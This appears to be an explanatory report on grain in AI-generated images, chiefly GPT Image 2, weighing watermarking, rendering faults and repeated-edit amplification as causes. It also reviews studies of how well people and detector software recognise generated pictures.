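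Other forum users reported related problems. One described a noisy square in the upper left corner of studio photographs, most often in wide 4K pictures, and faint stripes running from a person's skin into the background. Another saw the problem at both 2K and 4K.

In the developers' reports, the patches appeared in PNG files as well as JPEGs, so the final JPEG compression cannot be the whole explanation. They also appeared through two different services that give access to the models, so a fault in one of those services is unlikely. The developers inferred a problem in upscaling or tiling, which would fit the link with high resolution. Someone who replied on the forum reproduced the fault and reported it to the team internally, but did not give a cause.

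The affected pictures presumably also contained a SynthID watermark. The watermark alone would not obviously explain why the patches depended on the reference picture and the output size, but it could have interacted with a fault elsewhere.

### How repeated editing builds up a pattern

When someone asks a chatbot to change one detail of a picture, the system may regenerate the whole picture. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4o did this even when they used a brush to select a small area. Every pixel then goes through the image decoder again, along with any artifacts from the previous round.

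A pattern grows faster when the rounds reinforce each other. If each round adds a pattern with a strength of 1 brightness level to the same pixels, ten rounds add up to 10 levels. Random grain of the same strength that differs each round partly cancels out and reaches only about 3 levels. Growth is fastest if the model enhances the existing pattern as if it were real detail. If each round made it 30% stronger, the pattern from the first round alone would be nearly 14 times as strong after ten more rounds.

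In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) measured how artifacts build up over repeated edits in Nano Banana Pro. Starting from 13 clean generated pictures, they ran sequences of 100 edits, using each output as the next input. In most runs they asked only for an exact copy. Visible noise and distorted fine detail began to appear after about 5 to 10 rounds. When the model added a new object each round, the new object sometimes looked cleaner than the background, which had been through more rounds.

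Tang and colleagues tried 23 automatic quality scores, and 21 of them ranked some noisy pictures above clean ones. BRISQUE, a widely used score for which lower is better, fell from 34.1 for a clean picture to −9.8 after 20 rounds of copying, although the copy was plainly worse. A company that relied on such scores to check its editing tools could overlook the problem.

In *FreqEdit*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in two downloadable models, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image. After about five edits with either model, edges became too sharp and fine textures turned smooth or broke up. FLUX.1 Kontext also accumulated noise. To test whether fine detail was involved, the researchers sharpened or smoothed the original picture once before the first edit. Either change made the picture deteriorate much faster during editing, and people's bodies were visibly deformed by the third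 edit.

In Nano Banana Pro, the watermark might contribute to the noise that builds up over repeated edits, because each edit adds SynthID to an image that already carries it. Tang and colleagues attribute the noise to small editing errors, but they had no unmarked version of the model for comparison. Images from FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image also deteriorate, although neither model is known to use SynthID, which suggests that repeated editing is enough to cause the deterioration. Anyone investigating a strange texture, including the grain in GPT Image 2 pictures, should therefore start with a picture generated from text alone and never edited.

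## Was the grain in GPT Image 2 pictures a watermark?

Most of the noise that users complained about was probably not a watermark. It built up when ChatGPT reused earlier pictures in a chat, and users reported within days that the build-up had stopped, even though OpenAI kept watermarking its pictures. The cause of the fainter grain that remained is unknown. A fault in how the model draws fine detail fits the reports better than a watermark does, but nearly all the evidence comes from users' complaints.

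### What users reported

On 22 April 2026, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0, a user started a thread about its faults on the company's developer forum. An early copy of the opening post, titled *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 prompting tips, issues and bugs* (2026), described noise that ruined the pictures after three to five in the same chat. It also said that ChatGPT returned much the same picture when a user repeated a prompt. According to the post, the only remedy was to reload the page and start again.

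Users soon filled the thread with examples, describing specks, diagonal grids and checkerboards, mostly in clouds, foliage, soil and rough surfaces.

Users disagreed about whether the first picture in a chat was already affected. The thread's author could see a pattern in many first pictures. One user's first picture, of a dockworker on a rusty anchor, had noisy rust and ripples that blurred the ground. Another user in the thread saw a checkerboard in the soil of a first picture made from a text prompt alone, and it got worse when they changed the prompt. Others got clean first pictures when they did not supply a reference image.

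Even a new chat could involve reference images, because ChatGPT could search for examples when someone asked for a picture "in the style of" an artist. One user asked for Joan of Arc in the style of the painter Alphonse Mucha and saw in ChatGPT's notes that it had searched for examples. The picture had light and dark spots on Joan's outstretched arm.

By 27 April, the thread's author had reported a fix, saying that the noise no longer grew from one picture to the next and that repeating a prompt gave a new picture each time. One user objected that noise was still building up in their chats, even without uploads, and suggested that the fix had not reached their account yet. The thread's author later stressed that only the carry-over between pictures had gone and that a fainter noise remained. On 3 May, another post in the thread described pictures that looked well composed from a distance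 but broke up into grainy, ornament-like detail in stone, mud and vegetation when the user zoomed in.

These posts are reports from users, even though they are on OpenAI's own site. People who got clean pictures had little reason to join a thread about faults, so the thread can't show how common the noise was. Many users left out their prompts, and other participants complained that this made the results impossible to check. The forum's copies of the pictures are also poor for measuring fine patterns. In *Multiple gpt-image-1 high fidelity edits lead to grainy result*, a 2025 thread about an older OpenAI model, a user noted that the forum had converted their PNG to JPEG, which can add a grid of 8-pixel blocks.

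Several people independently described similar noise in similar subjects, and forum users found the same complaints on Reddit. These reports are reasonable evidence that the noise was real, but much weaker evidence about its cause, because the users could see only the finished pictures.

### What OpenAI's staff reportedly said

By early May, a user in the forum thread had copied several replies from the social network X that they attributed to Boyuan Chen, an OpenAI researcher on the team behind the image model. One read, "Yes, we've noticed this issue, working on a fix now!" The user gave no dates, and it is unclear exactly which complaints the replies answered. Another forum user similarly reported that Chen had promised to announce the fix when it was ready.

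By late August, the thread's author had mentioned a post by Peter Bakkum that reportedly said the team was working on the noise. OpenAI's *新しい ChatGPT Images が登場* (2025), the Japanese launch post for an earlier image model, lists Bakkum among the contributors.

If these second-hand reports are accurate, OpenAI's staff regarded the noise as a fault, so the company did not mean people to see it. That does not settle whether the watermark caused it. OpenAI had promised an "imperceptible" watermark, so a visible one would also be a fault that its researchers might well promise to fix.

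One forum user said OpenAI had confirmed "a bug in the render engine", but none of the replies attributed to Chen mentions a rendering bug or any other cause.

### The claim to have isolated the watermark

The X user pleometric claimed to have isolated the watermark in GPT Image 2 pictures. Glitchwire, a technology website, reported the claim and quoted pleometric's posts. Its article describes the retirement of DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 on 12 May 2026 as still to come, so the claim predates OpenAI's announcement on 19 May that it was adopting SynthID. The claim therefore concerns whatever mark OpenAI was using until then.

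According to Glitchwire, pleometric began investigating after noticing that video generators such as Wan produced checkered patterns when they started from GPT Image 2 pictures. Pleometric published images of the supposed watermark and linked it to the "fried look" that people see when they zoom in. They cautioned that other types of image might have different watermarks and that OpenAI might also be using other watermarking methods.

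The checkered videos suggest that the pictures contained a regular pattern that the video generators picked up and exaggerated. They don't show that anyone put it there on purpose, because a generator can leave a regular pattern by accident, as the grid in DALL·E 3 pictures suggests. To link the pattern to the watermark, pleometric would need other evidence, and Glitchwire does not report any.

OpenAI's description of the watermark also fits the claim poorly. In its safety report on the release, OpenAI called the watermark "content-specific", which suggests that it varies with the picture, so a single pattern shared by many pictures is unlikely to be the whole watermark. But OpenAI did not define the term, and one system's marks can vary with the picture and still look alike, as SynthID's do. Pleometric may have found part of the watermark, a trace of the generator, or both.

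The safety report is good evidence that OpenAI was "integrating" a watermark into this product. It does not mention grain, so it cannot show that the grain people saw was the watermark.

### What each explanation predicts

There are three main explanations for the noise. It may have been the watermark itself, or a rendering fault, meaning an unintended flaw in how the model produces pixels. Or reusing earlier pictures may have amplified a pattern that was at first too faint to bother anyone. Amplification is compatible with either of the other explanations, because the faint pattern could have come from the watermark or from a rendering fault.

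| | Visible watermark | Rendering fault | Amplification by reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed subjects | More grain only if the system marks texture more strongly | More grain if the fault arises in drawing fine detail | More grain wherever the original pattern was stronger |
| Flat pictures | Grain especially easy to see, unless the system weakens the mark there | Little grain if the fault affects only fine detail | Little grain at first, possibly more later |
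| First picture in a chat | Grain at its usual strength | Grain at its usual strength | Faint grain, or none that people notice |
| After ChatGPT stops reusing pictures | No change | No change | Growth stops and the faint pattern remains |
| After the switch to SynthID | Probably a change, if SynthID replaced a different mark | No change | Depends on where the faint pattern came from |

### Why the noise grew

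Amplification explains the growing noise well. The noise and the other original fault, near-identical pictures, disappeared at about the same time. Feeding earlier pictures into each new one would have caused both faults, and both would have ended if ChatGPT stopped doing it. The thread's author came to this conclusion, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Results from OpenAI's API fit the same explanation, since a developer can request each picture separately, without a chat history. One developer in the thread made six pictures through the API with the same prompt, and none lost detail. The thread's author still saw the pattern in API pictures, but found it much weaker than in those from ChatGPT. Another user compared one sunset from the API with one from ChatGPT and saw no real difference. That comparison could easily have missed the effect, because it used only one picture from each and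 a simple subject.

Users had reported a similar build-up a year earlier. In the 2025 thread about gpt-image-1, pictures became "super grainy" after a few rounds of editing. Some users suspected that their storage services were compressing the files between rounds, but others saw the same result with PNG files, which lose nothing when saved. *ChatGPT AI Art Generation Editing Broken*, a complaint from before GPT Image 2, describes static-like noise over edited pictures, sometimes covering only part of the image.

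OpenAI does not document an invisible watermark in its pictures from that period, so unless it was testing one without saying so, noise can build up in its image models without a watermark. The fault its developers fixed in 2025 may also be different from the one that appeared in 2026, so the older reports show only that this kind of noise does not require a watermark.

In the 2025 reports, several users noticed that the previews ChatGPT shows while it is working were clean and that the grain appeared only in the final picture. A watermark added at the end would have this effect, but so would a last step that enlarges or sharpens the picture. One user then ran a damaged picture of a house through ChatGPT twice. The first result was grainy again, while the second restored the house. A watermark on every finished picture should have affected both, so an intermittent fault is more likely.

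A watermark might still have contributed to the growth in noise in 2026. If ChatGPT reused a marked picture and added a new mark to the result, the marks could have accumulated. But OpenAI could stop most of the growth without removing its watermark, so much of the visible noise was not needed to identify the pictures.

### What caused the grain that remained?

The grain was strongest where a watermark should be hardest to see. In early May, the thread's author listed subjects that made it worse, including smoke, glitter, rough natural surfaces and many small plants. Plain backgrounds and uniform artificial surfaces suppressed it, and a cloudless blue sky caused no problem.

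By Bender and colleagues' rough figures, a watermark visible in gravel but not in a clear sky would have to be at least eight times as strong in the gravel. Many systems mark texture more strongly, but people aren't meant to notice the mark there either. A change of 8 brightness levels, about the smallest that people see in such texture, gives a PSNR of about 30 decibels if it affects every pixel. In Meta's comparison, the watermarks that Google had also tested with human raters had a PSNR of 41 decibels or more, averaged over the whole picture (a higher PSNR means a fainter mark). If the grain was a watermark, OpenAI would have had to misjudge its strength badly, though only in detailed areas.

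Some reports don't fit the pattern. One user posted a new, non-realistic graphic with visible blocks. Many users also complained about clouds, which are often soft and have little fine texture. Users may be calling more than one fault "grain".

Some of the damage also went beyond small changes in brightness. Besides the ornament-like detail in stone, a user noticed that a cloud behind a bird's wing looked like fabric. A rendering fault could cause this because the model generates the detail, whereas a program that watermarks a finished picture would only change its pixel values slightly.

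A watermark that influences the picture during generation could also have caused the grain. OpenAI did not say how its April watermark worked. The thread's author suspected something of this kind and asked the developers not to put "that stuff" into the model's internal representation. If OpenAI had used such a mark and then replaced it with SynthID, which it adds to finished pictures, the grain should have changed around 19 May. It is unknown whether it did, and the later post about Bakkum is not precisely dated. OpenAI may also have used SynthID from the start or kept an earlier mark alongside it.

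The effect of reference images also counts against a watermark. Several users saw far more noise when they supplied a reference image or ChatGPT searched for one. A mark that OpenAI adds to every picture should be there either way, whereas a generator copying fine detail from another image has more chances to make errors.

Prompts also seem to affect the noise, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the subjects they describe. A forum user made two pictures of a magical fox, one from a short prompt and one from a long prompt, and found more visible noise in the long-prompt picture. That prompt included "crisp textures" and floating particles, so the extra detail may explain the difference. Another pair of pictures showed a figure made of shattering obsidian. The second prompt specified large, smooth pieces and no repeating patterns, and its picture was much cleaner, but the thread's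 author still saw clusters of noise in the most detailed parts.

One participant argued that there was no bug and that people were getting bad results because they asked for contradictory things, such as a watercolour with the realism of a photograph. That may explain some of the examples, but not the noise in the dockworker picture, whose prompt consistently asked for a documentary photograph.

A rendering fault is therefore the most likely cause of the remaining grain. The exact fault is unknown because OpenAI has not published the model's design. The thread's author wondered whether the generator combined two drawing methods that worked poorly together, but called the idea "pure speculation".

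### Does the grain persist in Images 2.5?

The grain may be weaker in ChatGPT Images 2.5, but there is little good evidence. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026), OpenAI says that each new edit builds on earlier ones "without degrading image quality over time". If this is true in practice, it addresses the build-up of grain over repeated edits. The announcement does not mention grain in pictures that have not been edited.

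*GPT Image 2.5 Review*, by the AI software company MindStudio, reports that the noise is less pronounced but not completely gone. It is unclear which model MindStudio used for comparison, because the review calls the previous model "GPT Image 1" when it was GPT Image 2. The review also gives no count of affected pictures.

Users cannot always be sure which model they are judging. In *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT*, a forum thread about the launch, one user asked Codex for a picture from the new model and found version 2.0 named in the file's metadata. Another reported that ChatGPT sometimes showed one picture and then replaced it with a retouched version. A picture that seems new may therefore already have been edited, which makes reports about first pictures harder to interpret.

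OpenAI has since released another version, and its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises developers making a series of edits to check each intermediate result as well as the final one. If part of a picture has to remain identical, the guide recommends pasting the approved edit into the original. Edits can evidently still alter pixels outside the area the user wants to change, but it is unknown whether the edits leave a visible grain.

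### What would decide the matter?

OpenAI could settle the question by making the same pictures with and without its watermark, both in new chats and after several rounds of reuse. The watermark would be the cause if only the marked pictures from new chats were grainy, but not if the unmarked ones were just as grainy. The later rounds would show whether reuse amplifies the watermark, the model's own flaws or both.

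OpenAI can easily make pairs of marked and unmarked pictures with SynthID, but if the April watermark was added during generation, a marked picture may have no exact unmarked counterpart. OpenAI would then have to compare large groups of marked and unmarked pictures made from the same prompts, using the version of the model that was running at the time.

Outsiders could look for a change around 19 May if enough people had kept their original files. They would need to compare first outputs made from text alone, with similar subjects and the same quality setting, using graders who did not know the dates. If the graders found grain in 60% of the earlier pictures, about 95 pictures from each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%.

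A decrease in grain would suggest that an earlier watermark, since replaced by SynthID, had contributed to it, though OpenAI may have changed the model at the same time. If the grain stayed the same, an earlier watermark would be a less likely cause. But if OpenAI had been using SynthID since April, unchanged grain wouldn't show whether SynthID caused it.

OpenAI's API does not add the current watermark to images from two older models, gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5. While these models remain available, developers can use them to edit a picture repeatedly and measure how quickly noise builds up without the watermark. This would test whether OpenAI's image models can produce similar noise on their own, though it would not identify the grain in GPT Image 2 pictures.

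## Can people recognise a generated picture, or its model, by eye?

People can often tell a generated picture from a real photograph, but they make many mistakes in both directions. In experiments published since 2025, average accuracy ranges from 54%, barely better than guessing, to 85%, depending on the generator, the subject and how the researchers chose the pictures. There is less evidence on whether people can tell which model made a picture, but they did better than chance in two small tests. No one appears to have tested whether fine grain alone is enough.

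### Do models have a recognisable look?

Users often claim they can recognise a model by the look of its pictures. They describe a yellow cast in GPT-4o's pictures, noise like scattered confetti in DALL-E 3's, and a crisp, polished finish in Nano Banana Pro's. These descriptions are anecdotal. Nobody appears to have measured how often each trait occurs in that model's pictures, in other models' pictures and in photographs, so we can't judge how useful it is for identifying the model. A yellow cast, for example, is also common in photographs taken under indoor lamps.

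Two research teams have recorded their impressions of older models. In *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a co-author experienced with generated pictures tried to identify the source of 650 images and noted the features that revealed it in some of them. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues made more than 3,000 pictures with three generators for *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), and noticed that each generator had its own persistent faults.

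| Model | Reported look | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Unusual sharpness | One experienced viewer, 2024 |
| DALL-E 3 | Surreal or cartoonish scenes, repetitive patterns | One experienced viewer, 2024 |
| DALL-E 3 | Confetti-like noise | Anecdote |
| Midjourney 5 and 6 | Cinematic style | One experienced viewer and one research team, 2024 |
| Adobe Firefly Image 2 | Unnaturally cheerful people | One research team, 2024 |
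| Stable Diffusion | Malformed bodies in group pictures | One research team, 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Yellow cast | Anecdote, 2025 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Crisp, polished finish | Anecdote |
| GPT Image 2 | Grain in detailed subjects | Forum reports, 2026 |

In experiments, a well-known look has not made a model's pictures much easier to spot. When Kamali and colleagues compared portraits, viewers judged Midjourney's correctly 76% of the time, compared with 74% for Stable Diffusion's and 73% for Firefly's. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that people recognised 80.4% of ChatGPT's portraits from July 2025 and 88.9% of those from Google's Imagen 3. If a yellow cast had helped people recognise ChatGPT's portraits, they should have recognised more of them than of Imagen 3's.

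Nano Banana Pro's pictures passed for photographs even more often. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested six generators on the kind of photographs people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as pictures of a dented car or a torn shirt. Viewers judged 48.5% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures to be generated, the lowest share of the six, and 52.5% of those from gpt-image-1.5, the OpenAI model before GPT Image 2.

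The models may still have distinctive looks despite these results. Both teams modelled their generated pictures on real photographs, and Tan and colleagues also prompted for the flaws of everyday snapshots, which could have suppressed a model's usual style. Most participants may also not have known what to look for.

No one appears to have published an experiment on how well people recognise pictures from GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana 2, two of the newest models. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe the artifacts in these models' pictures as much weaker than those from earlier generators, but they tested software, not viewers.

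### Which kinds of tell have faded?

Of the visible signs that a picture was generated, garbled lettering has probably declined the most. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites announcements in which OpenAI and Alibaba describe generated posters, infographics and document-like pages in several languages. The paper adds that accuracy still varies with the script, the size of the letters and the layout. Nonsense in the small print can therefore still reveal a generated picture, but clean lettering is no longer good evidence that a picture is a photograph.

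When people explain why a picture looks generated, they most often mention errors of anatomy, such as extra fingers or merged limbs. In 2024, Kamali and colleagues collected 34,675 such comments from participants and used a language model to sort them. Anatomy came up in 61% of the comments, style in 30%, objects that could not work in 21% and violations of physics in 15%.

When the researchers inspected 218 harder pictures themselves, the types of error ranked differently. They found faulty objects in 59%, anatomical errors in 51%, stylistic flaws in 39% and violations of physics in 9%. The comments covered a wider range of pictures, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that viewers check hands and faces first and overlook errors such as slack guitar strings or a backpack strap that merges into a jacket. Nobody appears to have repeated the count with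 current models, so it is unclear how much less common either kind of error has become.

Shadows that point in different directions and reflections that do not match the scene are harder to use as signs of a generated picture. They were uncommon in the pictures the team inspected, and a fish-eye lens can produce odd perspective in a real photograph.

Signs of a generated picture in its texture and colour include waxy skin, overly soft hair and a painted look. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), an earlier report on the experiment with ChatGPT and Imagen 3 portraits, reports that phone users who said they relied on texture scored 4 percentage points higher than those who did not. The comparison allowed for age, sex and the other cues people reported. It doesn't show that relying on texture caused the higher scores, since people who are good at the task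 may also be better at describing what they see.

Composition can mislead viewers about both real and generated pictures. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed Microsoft's online "Real or Not" quiz and suggest that people have come to associate generated pictures with an over-refined, studio-like style. They did not test this, but it fits the quiz's three most misjudged pictures, which were all real photographs from the US National Archives with striking light and colour. Only 12.6% of answers identified one of them, a picture of American troops in Afghanistan, as real. Users can also avoid the polished style by asking a generator for an amateur snapshot.

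### When a high score only reflects suspicion

A viewer's accuracy on generated pictures means little without their accuracy on real ones, because someone who calls every picture fake will correctly identify every generated one.

Take a viewer who calls 80% of generated pictures fake, but also 50% of real ones. On a set with equal numbers of each, the viewer is right about 80% of the generated pictures and 50% of the real ones, an average of 65%. Psychologists separate the ability to tell the two apart from the tendency to say "fake" by calculating *sensitivity*:

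$$d' = z(H)-z(F).$$

Here $H$ is the share of generated pictures that the viewer calls fake, and $F$ is the share of real pictures that the viewer calls fake. The function $z$ converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.8)\approx 0.84$. This viewer's sensitivity is therefore 0.84. A viewer who cannot tell the two apart scores zero, no matter how often they call pictures fake. The average results in the portrait experiment correspond to a sensitivity of about 2.1.

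The weakness becomes obvious when most pictures are real. If 10 of 100 pictures are generated, the same viewer will flag 8 of them and 45 real ones, so only about 15% of the flagged pictures will be generated.

The mix of pictures also affects how to read the Microsoft quiz. Players were right 62% of the time overall, with 63% on generated pictures and about 60% on real ones, calculated from the published totals. About two thirds of the pictures were generated, so someone who always answered "AI" would have scored about 68%, better than the average player.

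Tan and colleagues' results resemble the worked example. Their viewers caught 71% of generated receipts and lists but also mistook 51% of real ones for generated, often because of creases, warping or uneven alignment. Advice to look harder for flaws could therefore make people worse at judging receipts. With damaged electronics, viewers caught only 57% of generated pictures but mistook just 31% of real ones for generated, so they told the two apart slightly better overall.

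Tan and colleagues' viewers called 48.5% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures generated, but only 35.8% of real photographs. The difference suggests that people did notice something, though the sensitivity is only about 0.3. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from a coin flip, but if the pictures had looked exactly like photographs, viewers should have flagged about 36% of them, not 50%.

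### What the main experiments found

The experiments differ too much to give a single figure for human ability. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people judged deliberately difficult Midjourney pictures and did little better than guessing. People did far better in a study by Kim and colleagues, which used only portraits matched to real faces.

| Study | Viewers | Source of generated pictures | Viewing time | Real pictures judged correctly | Generated pictures judged correctly |
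|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roca and colleagues | 12,500 | DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6 and others | Unknown | About 60% | 63% |
| Kamali and colleagues | 37,568 in the main phase | Midjourney, Firefly, Stable Diffusion | From 1 second to unlimited | 74% | 76% |
| Pavão | 165 | Midjourney | 7.3 seconds on average | 54% for both kinds together | 54% for both kinds together |
| Kim and colleagues | 1,667 | ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Imagen 3 | Unknown | 85.7% | 84.7% |
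| Tan and colleagues | 136 | Six generators, including Nano Banana Pro and gpt-image-1.5 | Unlimited, median 42 seconds | 64.2% | 65.4% |

Recognition rates also vary widely between generators. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, viewers recognised 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 83% of those from Tencent's Hunyuan-Image-3.0, but only about half of those from the three generators that were hardest to recognise. The Hunyuan result may be too high, because the researchers masked the bottom of each picture to hide a visible watermark, and the masking could have been a clue.

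It is hard to say whether people are getting worse at recognising generated pictures as generators improve. In *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), participants judged 66.9% of real and 55.8% of generated pictures correctly. Tan and colleagues' overall results are no worse, but their viewers saw pictures of different subjects, from a mixture of generators whose output was easy or difficult to recognise. A fair comparison would need similar viewers to judge pictures of the same subjects from successive models.

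Players of the Microsoft quiz were most accurate with pictures of people and least accurate with natural and urban landscapes. Among pictures of people, Kamali and colleagues found close-up portraits slightly harder to judge than full-length figures or posed groups. A portrait with a blurred background has fewer hands, objects and other details that a generator could get wrong.

### Time, confidence and selection

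People tell generated pictures from real ones more accurately when they can look for longer. Kamali and colleagues randomly limited how long a picture stayed on the screen. People judged 72% of both real and generated pictures correctly after one second and 77% after five. At 20 seconds, accuracy on generated pictures reached 82%, while accuracy on real ones had stopped improving. Extra time helped people most in spotting faulty objects.

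Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, with accuracy of 72% for the fastest fifth of answers and 61% for the slowest. But their viewers chose how long to look and probably spent more time on the difficult pictures, so the random time limits are better evidence of what extra viewing time does.

Viewers are more often right when they are more confident, but they still make mistakes when they feel certain. In Tan and colleagues' study, viewers rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They were right about 30% of the time at level 2 and 82% of the time when completely certain. In the portrait experiment, people who were more confident of their ability also tended to score higher. Average accuracy in that experiment fell with age, from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for those in their sixties.

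The generated pictures people see online may be harder to recognise than a generator's typical output, because users tend to discard the failures. To measure this effect, Kamali and colleagues took 39 of the pictures they had selected for realism and made 482 more from the same prompts, without selecting the best. The selected pictures were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones. Yet Tan and colleagues used the first complete picture from each prompt, and viewers still missed about half of those from the generators whose pictures were hardest to recognise. Users of newer models may therefore need to discard fewer pictures to get a convincing one.

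People can also become overconfident because they remember the generated pictures they spotted but rarely find out about the ones they mistook for photographs. Viewers in Tan and colleagues' study did not improve over 20 pictures, as one would expect if people learn little from practice without feedback.

### Does training help?

In *Human vs. AI* (2024), participants with more experience of viewing and making generated pictures tended to be better at recognising them. This suggests that people can learn the skill, but those who are already good at it may also be more likely to take an interest in generated pictures.

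Some training mainly makes people more suspicious. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier courses. One improved recognition of generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but reduced accuracy on real faces by 5 points. Written checklists without examples made no significant difference.

In a 2024 experiment, an expert gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with 50 generated pictures and 7 real ones. Each analyst judged 40 pictures before the lesson and another 40 after it. One group judged set A first and set B second, and the other did the reverse, so the researchers could compare how trained and untrained analysts judged the same pictures.

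The paper reports a gain of 9 percentage points, due mainly to a gain of 14 points on real photographs. Those figures come from a calculation that subtracts one group's improvement from the other's. Both groups had the same lesson, so its average effect cancels out, and the result mostly reflects the difference in difficulty between the two sets. The paper's other estimates make it possible to compare each set with itself:

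| Pictures | Set A, untrained → trained | Set B, untrained → trained | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | 3 points |
| Generated | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | 8 points |

On this comparison, the lesson helped more with generated pictures than with real ones, the reverse of the paper's conclusion. It still seems to have made analysts better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Accuracy on real photographs did not fall, and in a separate analysis in the paper, sensitivity rose by a statistically significant 0.36. However, every analyst had the lesson, so some of the gain could have come from practice.

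Before the lesson, analysts who had never done digital forensics scored 63%, while those with experience scored about 74%, whether they had more or less than a year of it. These figures are rough because each group had only about ten people. The generated pictures came from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, so it is unknown whether the lesson would help with GPT Image 2 or Nano Banana Pro.

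### Can people name the model?

A person who correctly identifies a picture as generated may not know which model made it. Only two of these studies tested whether people could identify the model, and neither included GPT Image 2 or a Nano Banana model.

In *Detecting Origin Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, an experienced co-author tried to identify each of 650 images as a real photograph or the output of one of 12 generators. The co-author got 37.2% right, far above the 7.7% expected from guessing. But real photographs were among the easier sources to identify. If the images were evenly divided among the 13 sources and the co-author recognised every photograph, the score on generated pictures alone would have been 32%.

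Some of the sources were also closely related, such as several versions of Stable Diffusion, which the co-author found hard to tell apart. Naming only the model family would have been easier. One practised person could recognise some models some of the time, but we can't tell from this result how common the ability is.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, tested 69 people on four more recent models that anyone can download: HiDream-O1-Dev, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512. Each participant studied nine pictures from each of two models, labelled only as sets A and B, and then sorted ten new pictures into the two sets. All the models generated pictures from the same prompts, so participants could not tell the sets apart by subject matter.

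Participants were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A one-sentence hint about differences between the models raised this to 71.6%. Software was almost perfect on the same pairs of models, so the pictures contained far more information about their source than people used.

Individual scores varied widely, but this is weak evidence that some people have a talent for the task. Each person saw only ten pictures, so even if everyone had the same ability, their scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points.

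The task was also easier in one respect than recognising a model in everyday life. Participants had labelled examples in front of them and only two possible answers, whereas someone who finds a picture online has to consider dozens of models and ordinary photographs too. But the participants were new to these models' images, and a long-term user might have done better.

### Is fine grain enough?

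None of these experiments tests fine grain as a cue on its own. The hint from Peng and colleagues covered several differences, so the improvement could have come from any of them. "Texture" in the portrait experiment could mean waxy skin or soft hair as easily as a pattern a few pixels wide. *AI-Generated Images* (2026) describes human perception of artifacts in generated pictures as "under-explored".

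Some of the experiments would have hidden much of the grain. Tan and colleagues showed pictures at no more than 450 pixels high and disabled zooming. On an ordinary screen, shrinking a picture from 1,024 pixels to 450 removes any pattern that repeats more often than about every 4.6 pixels, or blurs it into something coarser. The portraits in Kim and colleagues' experiment were 512 pixels wide, smaller than ChatGPT normally produces. Despite the poor results at these sizes, someone might still be able to recognise a model's grain at full size.

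Grain might help people tell which model made a picture. Peng and colleagues' software could identify the four models almost perfectly from texture measurements alone, including how neighbouring pixels differ. However, the texture differences may be too faint for people to see.

A direct test would use full-size pictures of the same subjects from several models, each in its original form and with the finest detail smoothed away. Viewers would practise on labelled examples, then name the model that made each picture. If they did much better with the originals, fine detail would be helping them. The researchers would also need to add one model's grain to another's pictures, to check whether viewers were responding to the grain itself or to other detail that the smoothing removed.

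Most of the users who complained about grain in GPT Image 2 pictures knew which model had made them because they had generated the pictures themselves. Noticing a pattern in a picture from a known source is much easier than identifying the source from the pattern. Without a test on unlabelled pictures, confident claims of recognising a model by its grain are only anecdotal.

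## Can software recognise generated images without reading a watermark?

Software can often recognise a generated picture without reading a watermark, but it makes more mistakes on pictures from new commercial generators than on those in older benchmarks. In two 2026 tests with pictures from GPT Image 2, individual programs were right 54% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some programs can also name the model that made a picture, but light compression or resizing may destroy the traces they rely on. If a company watermarks all its pictures, it is hard to tell whether a program has learned to recognise the generator or the watermark.

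### How a passive detector works

A *passive detector* recognises generated pictures by their statistical properties, without a secret key or help from the generator's developer. Researchers train a program on labelled photographs and generated pictures to give the generated ones higher scores. They then choose a threshold, and the program flags any new picture that scores above it.

Generated images may differ from real ones in texture, spectrum or content. *GenShield* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how detectors have changed. Early detectors looked for unusual spatial frequencies, unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels, and the errors that remain when software reconstructs a picture. Later ones are built on large networks that can already recognise objects and scenes, so they can also respond to what a picture shows. Some recent detectors use language models to explain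 their results.

A real-or-fake detector only has to find a difference between generated pictures and photographs. Identifying the model that made a picture, called *attribution*, is harder because the program also has to tell generators apart.

### The benchmark for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on pictures they had generated in three ways. They made some from written prompts. For others, they had a program describe a real picture in words and gave the generator that description. For the rest, they gave the generator a real picture and an instruction to change part of it, such as the text in a screenshot.

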